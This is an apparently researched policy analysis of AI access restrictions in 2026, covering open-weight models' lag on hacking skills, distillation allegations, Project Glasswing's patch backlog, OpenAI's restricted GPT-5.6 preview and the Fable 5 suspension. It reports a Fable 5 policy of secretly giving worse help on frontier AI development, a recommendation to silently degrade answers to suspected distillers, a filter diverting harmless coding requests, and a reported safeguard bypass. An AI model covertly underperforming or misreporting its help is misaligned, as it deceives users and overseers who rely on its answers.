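In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a corporate one where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the corporate network, it got as far as a model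 from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Others have measured different skills. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 both on hacking and overall. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running record in *Open-weight models*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka applied one fixed index to models released since May 2024, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results in Japanese.

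| Source | Date (2026) | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Overall capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
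| Epoch AI | October | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December | Overall capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The shortest estimates therefore probably understate the lag in practical work.

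The lag also grows between open-model releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. On 3 December, when Fable 5.1 was 93 days old, Kimi was still the best open model on Raschka's index. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337, so no open model matched it yet.

One lag does not reliably predict the next, particularly after a big advance. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than anything before them. Mythos Preview is a good test of the delay argument because Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *Anthropic's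 GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On that test, restricting Mythos Preview delayed wider access to similar capability by about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about open models, but Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months, which is not very different.

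Z.ai also held back its model's weights. It announced a two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. So suppliers of substitutes can add to a delay themselves, though in this case not by much.

### When everyone gets the substitute at once

All these lags are shorter than the average waits in Commey's baseline, which suggests that his rates are too low for both groups. Raising them would not fix the larger problem, which is that his model assumes adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. An open-weight release reaches both on the same day, and Commey lists the absence of such "common shocks" among his model's limitations.

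At the baseline rates in the worked example, the average defender waits 4.5 months longer than the average sophisticated adversary. If somebody publishes an equivalent open-weight model after exactly six months and everyone can use it, nobody waits longer than six months. The adversaries' average lead then shrinks to about nine days, which hardly matters.

The release also ends the opportunists' wait. Commey assumes that they gain almost the full capability from publication, which is right over three months but not over a year, because by then they would have had the open model for six months anyway. A developer that withholds a model under these conditions delays all three groups by up to six months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the second premise, that somebody uses the time well.

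### Distillation

Some developers of substitutes use the models that American companies restrict to train their own. In this method, called distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for a November 2026 article, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba, a Chinese technology company.

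Some developers are short of computing power, partly because of American limits on chip exports. Distillation lets them get a computation-heavy answer once and reuse it. It can transfer selected skills, but not everything the teacher model can do. Distillation is common worldwide and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies got around restrictions by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and by sharing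 premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the agencies, when an American company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software switched automatically to another. The agencies also allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The spokesperson also accused Washington of double standards, since some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The Commerce Ministry mainly defended the practice, while the foreign ministry credited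 China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

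The published evidence does not show that distillation is the main reason. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it is the core of the companies' strategy. But a developer might collect billions of words of output because it is cheap, even if it helps only a little. Parts of the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

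In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped Kimi K3 but was far from the only reason for its performance. K3 is the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he attributes many of its gains to size. He notes that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That is evidence against a sudden boost from Fable 5's data, but distillation could still be important, because earlier models on the same trend may have benefited from it too.

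Stricter access controls at American companies would make people wait longer for substitutes if distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. If distillation is a minor factor, the controls would mostly inconvenience customers. For example, the agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would give worse answers, without warning, to legitimate users flagged by mistake.

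The lag has not visibly lengthened since the advisory. It was 95 days for Kimi K3 in July and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared in November. But Moonshot AI may have collected its data before any new defences were in place, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether they work. A better test would be whether open models take longer to match closed models that few people can query than to match those on general sale.

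A company that restricts its own model can do little alone to delay other developers, because they can learn from its competitors' models. The agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (word fragments) of GPT-5.5's output by the middle of 2026. If that is right, Z.ai learned from another of the strongest hacking models available despite Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview.

### What counts as having access

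In Commey's model a person either has an adequate substitute or does not. In practice access comes in degrees, partly because running a model is often harder than downloading it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware reports that, on a widely used index, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points lower than the best open model overall, and the best one for a single chip scores 23 points lower. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. For someone with only a home computer, the relevant lag may therefore be closer to a year than to four months.

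People without the hardware can pay a company to run an open model for them. That suits a small business, but a criminal may worry that the company keeps records. Hardware requirements can therefore slow opportunistic criminals more than defenders, if the defenders are allowed to send their data to an outside company.

Commercial models can also refuse to help defenders who have accounts. When Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first asked commercial models to analyse the attack. They refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models were not an adequate substitute for an open one in this investigation, but Commey does not conclude that open models are better for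 defence in general, because nobody ran the same investigation with both kinds of model.

Access to a model also has little effect until someone puts the model to use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Commey tested this point by adding a delay between publication and effective use. At his baseline, immediate publication with safeguards beat a head start for selected defenders only when defenders in general could put the published model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries could. A forecast that compares only when people obtain a model leaves out these differences in how soon they can use it.

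### Harm that cannot be undone

Restriction may be justified even if it gives adversaries an access advantage, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back published weights. Commey models this irreversibility as a one-off expected loss at publication. In the case most favourable to publication, every sophisticated adversary already has a substitute, and restriction deprives only defenders and opportunists. Even then, at his discount rate, an irreversible loss of 10 units outweighs a net benefit from publication of up to 3.5 units a year for ever. If the possible loss is a catastrophe, permanent restriction can be the better choice however fast adversaries find substitutes.

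Commey's model takes the size of that loss as an input and cannot estimate it, so two people who agree on every waiting time can still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the loss. The relevant figure is the extra loss that this particular publication would cause. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, people have copies that nobody can recall, so publishing a second one adds less risk. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore compare its model with the best open model at the time, and repeat the comparison whenever a better open model appears.

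## Whether early recipients can use a head start

Delaying a model's public release protects people only if someone uses the extra time. A developer can try to make this happen with a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders have the model before the public does.

Commey states the condition for such a window to work. Let T_P be the time when the defenders' protection is in place, T_S the time when a sophisticated adversary gets an adequate substitute, and τ the length of the window. The window works if

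T_P < min(T_S, τ)

Protection must therefore be in place before the adversary has a substitute and before public release. T_P is the time from when defenders receive the model to when the protection works, so it includes everything from finding a flaw to installing the fix.

### The probability that a window works

Commey again assumes exponential waiting times and treats the two as independent. The probability that the defenders succeed is then

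P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is in years. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the probability that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The term in brackets is the probability that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

For a three-month window (τ = 0.25) and Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95, the possible outcomes are:

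| Average time to deploy protection | μ | Defenders finish first | Adversary finds a substitute first | Window closes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 26 | 96% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Six months | 2 | 35% | 17% | 48% |

These inputs are illustrative. Commey notes that nobody has measured the time from access to deployed protection either.

Slow defenders fail mainly because public release comes before they finish deploying. If they need six months on average, extending the window from three to six months raises their chance of success from 35% to 52%. Halving their deployment time instead raises it to 57%. Without that speedup, no window gets them above 68%, because some adversaries will find a substitute first. In an extreme case from Commey, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then has an 11% chance of working, so the length of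 a head start is a poor measure of its value.

The formula describes one representative deployment, but real defenders have queues of flaws to fix. Suppose a volunteer who works on one flaw at a time needs two weeks to fix each, and receives ten reports on the same day. The last fix arrives after 20 weeks, and the average wait is 11 weeks. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders.

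### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic believed the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

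Anthropic called its early-access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.

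Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests clients' security, told IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) that defenders had a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" before attackers got a follow-on model. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), the head of the Linux Foundation, predicted that the new models could dramatically reduce the security work of overworked open-source maintainers because they could supply workable fixes as well as find flaws. Neither man gave a number or a date for his forecast.

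Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, worried that the programme would create a store of unfixed flaws that governments and criminals would want to steal. If they succeeded, the head start would help the attackers.

### The first six weeks

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

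Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 as serious.

Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). It gave three explanations for the low number. First, the software industry normally allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, and most of that time remained. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Third, open-source maintainers already had too much to do. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

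Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. In the worked example, that speed gives a 96% chance of success. But the average can't include flaws that were still waiting for a patch.

Companies that fixed their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into a release. These companies employ the people who write the fixes and can take them off other work, while an outside researcher who reports a flaw has to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

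Fast repair did not require the early-access model. Anthropic had started selling a scanning tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said these businesses were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. It did not say how severe those flaws were, so they may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that control over the code mattered more than access to the best model.

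On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said Anthropic would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed. Competitors came close sooner than the forecast suggested. OpenAI reported later in June that its GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks, and GLM-5.3 came close on the Chrome test in August.

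### What maintainers had fixed by November

Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026) preserves some of the May figures for flaws of all severities, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
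| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over this period, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 149. At the maintainers' pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This estimate overstates the problem because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check will turn out to be mistakes.

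The later figures can also be checked against Anthropic's hope in May that many more patches would soon arrive. By early September the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, and Anthropic counted 421 patches in total. Even if all of those patches fixed flaws from the May group, only 26% of the group had been patched. If all the reports were correct and waiting times were exponential, the average wait for a patch was at least ten months, and a flaw had at best a 23% chance of being patched within three months. If only half the reports were correct, the average wait was at least four months and the chance was just under half at best. Both estimates are optimistic for defenders because they leave out the time before the report and the time users take to install the patch.

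VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. The company, which sells data on security flaws, counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and called the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Anthropic's patch count rose by 208 between VulnCheck's two reviews, so repairs had not stalled.

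VulnCheck also misread the 1,654 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), provides better evidence for the concern, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

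However, VulnCheck is right about the burden on maintainers. Anthropic had been paying outside firms to check its findings, but this was too slow. By 8 October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It had already sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once.

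Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported on 34 of the findings he received from Anthropic. He decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be posted publicly, because so many were arriving from all sources. Reports that waste maintainers' time can therefore make them less willing to handle later reports privately, and a defender-first window depends on private handling.

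More help with repairs might raise the share of flaws that get fixed. The security firm Trail of Bits writes patches as well as reports, and maintainers have accepted 466 fixes for its 2,036 reports across 70 projects, or 23%. KIberblick's much smaller scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, and 80% of its 120 findings now have a fix. These rates are hard to compare because the projects and flaws differ. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check AI-assisted findings and pass them to the right defenders, but Commey found no figures for repair times in the announcement.

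Anthropic's record covers only open-source software. It leaves out the flaws that Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. So the public evidence comes mostly from open-source software, the part of Glasswing where repair is hardest. Large companies may well have used their head start successfully, as Mozilla did, but no public total of their fixes exists to confirm it.

### From a published patch to an installed one

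A patch protects people only after they install it, and until then it can put them in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, said in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives attackers a complete blueprint.

Attackers can act quickly once flaws are published. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers, and put unpatched copies online as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reported that attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. Attacks on decoys do not show how many clinics were breached, but a clinic that installs updates once a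 month would have been exposed for weeks.

Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how widely people have installed them. When forecasting whether a head start will work, the time the slowest important user takes to install a patch may matter more than the time the maintainer takes to produce it.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's total in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue of public flaws had passed 100,000. For the first half of the year, VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was about the same, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

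By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them, or 0.45%. If attackers used these flaws at the same rate as other AI-discovered ones, we would expect attacks using about six, with roughly a 7% chance of seeing two or fewer, so the lower rate may be luck. Many of the flaws were also recent, and attackers may not have had time to use them. Among flaws exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

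The low rate could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, which is how VulnCheck interprets it, or that the head start worked and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

If attackers use about one flaw in a hundred, defenders could get most of the benefit by fixing a small number quickly, provided they knew which ones. The model's severity ratings are a poor guide. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Abdullahi recommends also considering whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and what damage an attack would do to the business.

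### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 gave early recipients a different kind of head start. About 20 companies approved by the US government got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week. It set no end date for the limited release but aimed for general release "in the coming weeks".

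The government had asked for the restriction two weeks after forcing Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, which were concerned that a capable model could be misused.

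OpenAI agreed but objected to the process. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the process a short-term step towards wider availability and said it should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders. OpenAI hoped to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. These safeguards included software that pauses a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews it.

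A few weeks is long enough to find common problems of the second kind. If the safeguards wrongly block a routine security task, some of the companies will notice within days and complain. Rarer problems are easy to miss. A problem that would affect 5% of customers has a 36% chance of affecting none of 20 companies, if those companies are typical customers.

The early recipients were not typical users, since OpenAI described them as trusted partners, so their behaviour could reveal little about how often strangers would try to misuse the model. OpenAI assessed the risk of misuse through testers who deliberately tried to break the safeguards and automated attacks that had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Such tests can find weaknesses in a few weeks, but they cannot show how many people will look for them after release.

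The preview was also too short for most repairs. If it had lasted four weeks, defenders who needed an average of two weeks to deploy a fix would have had an 84% chance of finishing in time at Commey's baseline λ, and those who needed an average of six months would have had a 14% chance. OpenAI announced no target for fixes and did not tie general release to any amount of repair work. Commey recommends tying the end of a defender-first window to repair results, including tested patches, coverage of the open-source code that other software relies on, and support for organisations that could not deploy the fixes without help.

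## What users do when access is restricted, withdrawn or widened

Most people affected by access decisions are ordinary users rather than attackers or defenders. They include programmers in the middle of a project and people who like talking to a particular chatbot. When a company withdraws a model they use, they can wait for it to return, switch to another model, split their work among several models, or give up the task.

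Waiting delays work and giving up loses it. Switching sends money to a competitor, possibly a foreign one. Splitting takes effort but makes the next withdrawal less painful. Suppose a software company sends 1,000 tasks a week to one model, and the model disappears for three weeks:

| Response | During the three weeks | After the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Few tasks | More than 1,000 a week for a while, as the company catches up |
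| Switching | About 1,000 a week on another model | The other model may keep the work |
| Splitting | About 1,000 a week across several models | The restored model gets part of the work |
| Giving up | Few tasks | The missing tasks never reappear |

After a model is withdrawn, customers who are waiting for it look the same as customers who have given up, until the model comes back. Customers who switch to another model also seem to have given up if a researcher sees only the first model's records. To tell these responses apart, a researcher would have to follow the same customers before, during and after the withdrawal, across every model they use, and count their tasks. AI companies see only what customers do on their own services, and most public figures are totals, which can stay the same even if all the customers change.

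### Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, on 9 June 2026. A few Project Glasswing partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model on general sale. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June and would then have to buy usage credits.

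The 319-page document that accompanied the release disclosed a hidden restriction. If someone asked for help developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 would deliberately give worse help without telling the user. When it detected a risky question about hacking or biology, however, it openly passed the question to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the hidden restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

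That forecast counted requests, but the limit gave far more people a reason to distrust the model, because nobody could tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour.

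Anthropic backed down within two days and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. From then on, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. People who see the notice can take the same question to a competitor, which they would have no reason to do if they did not know that the model's answers were being limited.

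At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Willison (2026) quoted the company's response in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. He also recorded that his own access ended at 9:59 p.m., when he got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

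The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A forecast based only on the text of the order would have been wrong about every American customer. Because Americans also lost access, researchers could not use them as a control group for foreign users. Some Italians looked for VPNs during the 2023 ChatGPT ban, but a VPN could not get around a worldwide suspension.

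Officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one and sent them to Opus 4.8, so some users switched models without choosing to. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, a benchmarking group called BridgeMind reran its tests and found that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the drop on these diversions, but nobody had independently checked its results.

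Anthropic planned to let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and then to require credits. Some users called this a bait and switch, although Anthropic had announced the move to credits at launch. Anthropic then repeatedly postponed the deadline, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 July. From 20 July, it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans, still at half of the usage limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers had little reason to pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model when a rival's plan included a comparable one.

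The deadlines affected how people used the model. Willison wrote that many had been losing sleep trying to make the most of Fable 5 before they lost access. Usage in early July may therefore overstate how much the same people would use a model they expected to keep.

### Anthropic's share on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account, and it publishes how much traffic each model gets. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post written just after Fable 5's return, used these records to ask who gained from the suspension. It counted prompt tokens, meaning the text that users send to a model:

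| Share of prompt tokens, June 2026 | 2–8 | 9–15 | 16–22 | 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
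| All traffic (trillions of tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The post concluded that Anthropic had lost 3.1 percentage points of share, mostly to GLM. That figure starts from the week Anthropic released Fable 5, when its share was 20.7%. The loss is 1.5 points if measured from the week before, when its share was 19.1%.

The right baseline is the share Anthropic would have had in late June without the suspension, and neither week measures that. Fable 5 was not yet public in the first week and was available for only about four days of the second. If Anthropic's share was back at 19.1% for the remaining three days, it must have averaged about 21.9% while Fable 5 was available, which would make the loss 4.3 points. But part of the launch traffic probably came from people trying out a new model, and that would have faded even without the suspension.

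Closed models were also losing market share on OpenRouter before the suspension. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) found that closed models' share of tokens had fallen from 60% in March to 40% in mid-June, a drop of a third in three months. At that rate, Anthropic's share would have fallen from 19.1% to 17.4% by the end of June without the suspension, and the actual figure was 17.6%. The existing trend could therefore explain all of the smaller estimate, though the suspension may still have had an effect if Anthropic had been doing better than other closed developers.

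Anthropic's weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens before Fable 5 came out to 5.95 trillion in release week, then slipped to 5.63 trillion by the end of June. Its share of traffic fell below the starting point because total traffic on OpenRouter grew by a third.

### What GLM gained

GLM's reported rise from zero to 6.7% is partly an error. In the post's daily figures, the older GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8% of the total. The weekly percentages for late June match the daily figures for GLM-5.2 alone, so the weekly table seems to have left out GLM-5.1. With both models included, GLM's share rose from about 1.8% to 7.2%.

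Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 disappeared. If Anthropic's customers had been rushing to GLM, some of them should have turned up before then, but GLM traffic was below normal on all three days in between:

| | GLM tokens per day (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2–12 June, average | 63 |
| Saturday 13 June | 42 |
| Sunday 14 June | 36 |
| Monday 15 June | 50 |
| Tuesday 16 June (GLM-5.2 released) | 262 |
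| Wednesday 17 June (weights published) | 600 |

Two of the low days fell on a weekend, but that doesn't explain the low Monday. Developers may have been waiting for something better than GLM-5.1, in which case the suspension and the launch combined to raise GLM's traffic. More likely, most of the growth would have happened without the suspension. Between release week and the last week of June, GLM's weekly traffic rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens while Anthropic's fell by 0.3 trillion. Even if all of Anthropic's net loss went to GLM, that would be only about a sixth of GLM's gain.

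GLM-5.2 was also an odd replacement for Fable 5. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reported that it ranked just behind Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks. Anyone who had lost Fable 5 and cared mainly about quality could still use Opus 4.8, as Anthropic suggested in its error message. GLM-5.2's main attraction was its price, about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, which would have appealed to developers whether or not Fable 5 was available. The switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 may well have been the most common one, but the OpenRouter table cannot show it because it leaves Anthropic's share unchanged.

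The launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July gives a rough idea of how much traffic a strong open-weight model can gain when a competing model hasn't been suspended. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reported that Kimi traffic on the gateway more than quadrupled in July, while Fable 5 was on sale.

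Separating the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's launch would require records of individual customers. OpenRouter could compare developers who had used Fable 5 before 12 June with similar developers who had never tried it. If the Fable 5 users took up GLM-5.2 faster, the suspension probably pushed some of them towards it. If both groups took it up equally fast, the launch alone would be the better explanation.

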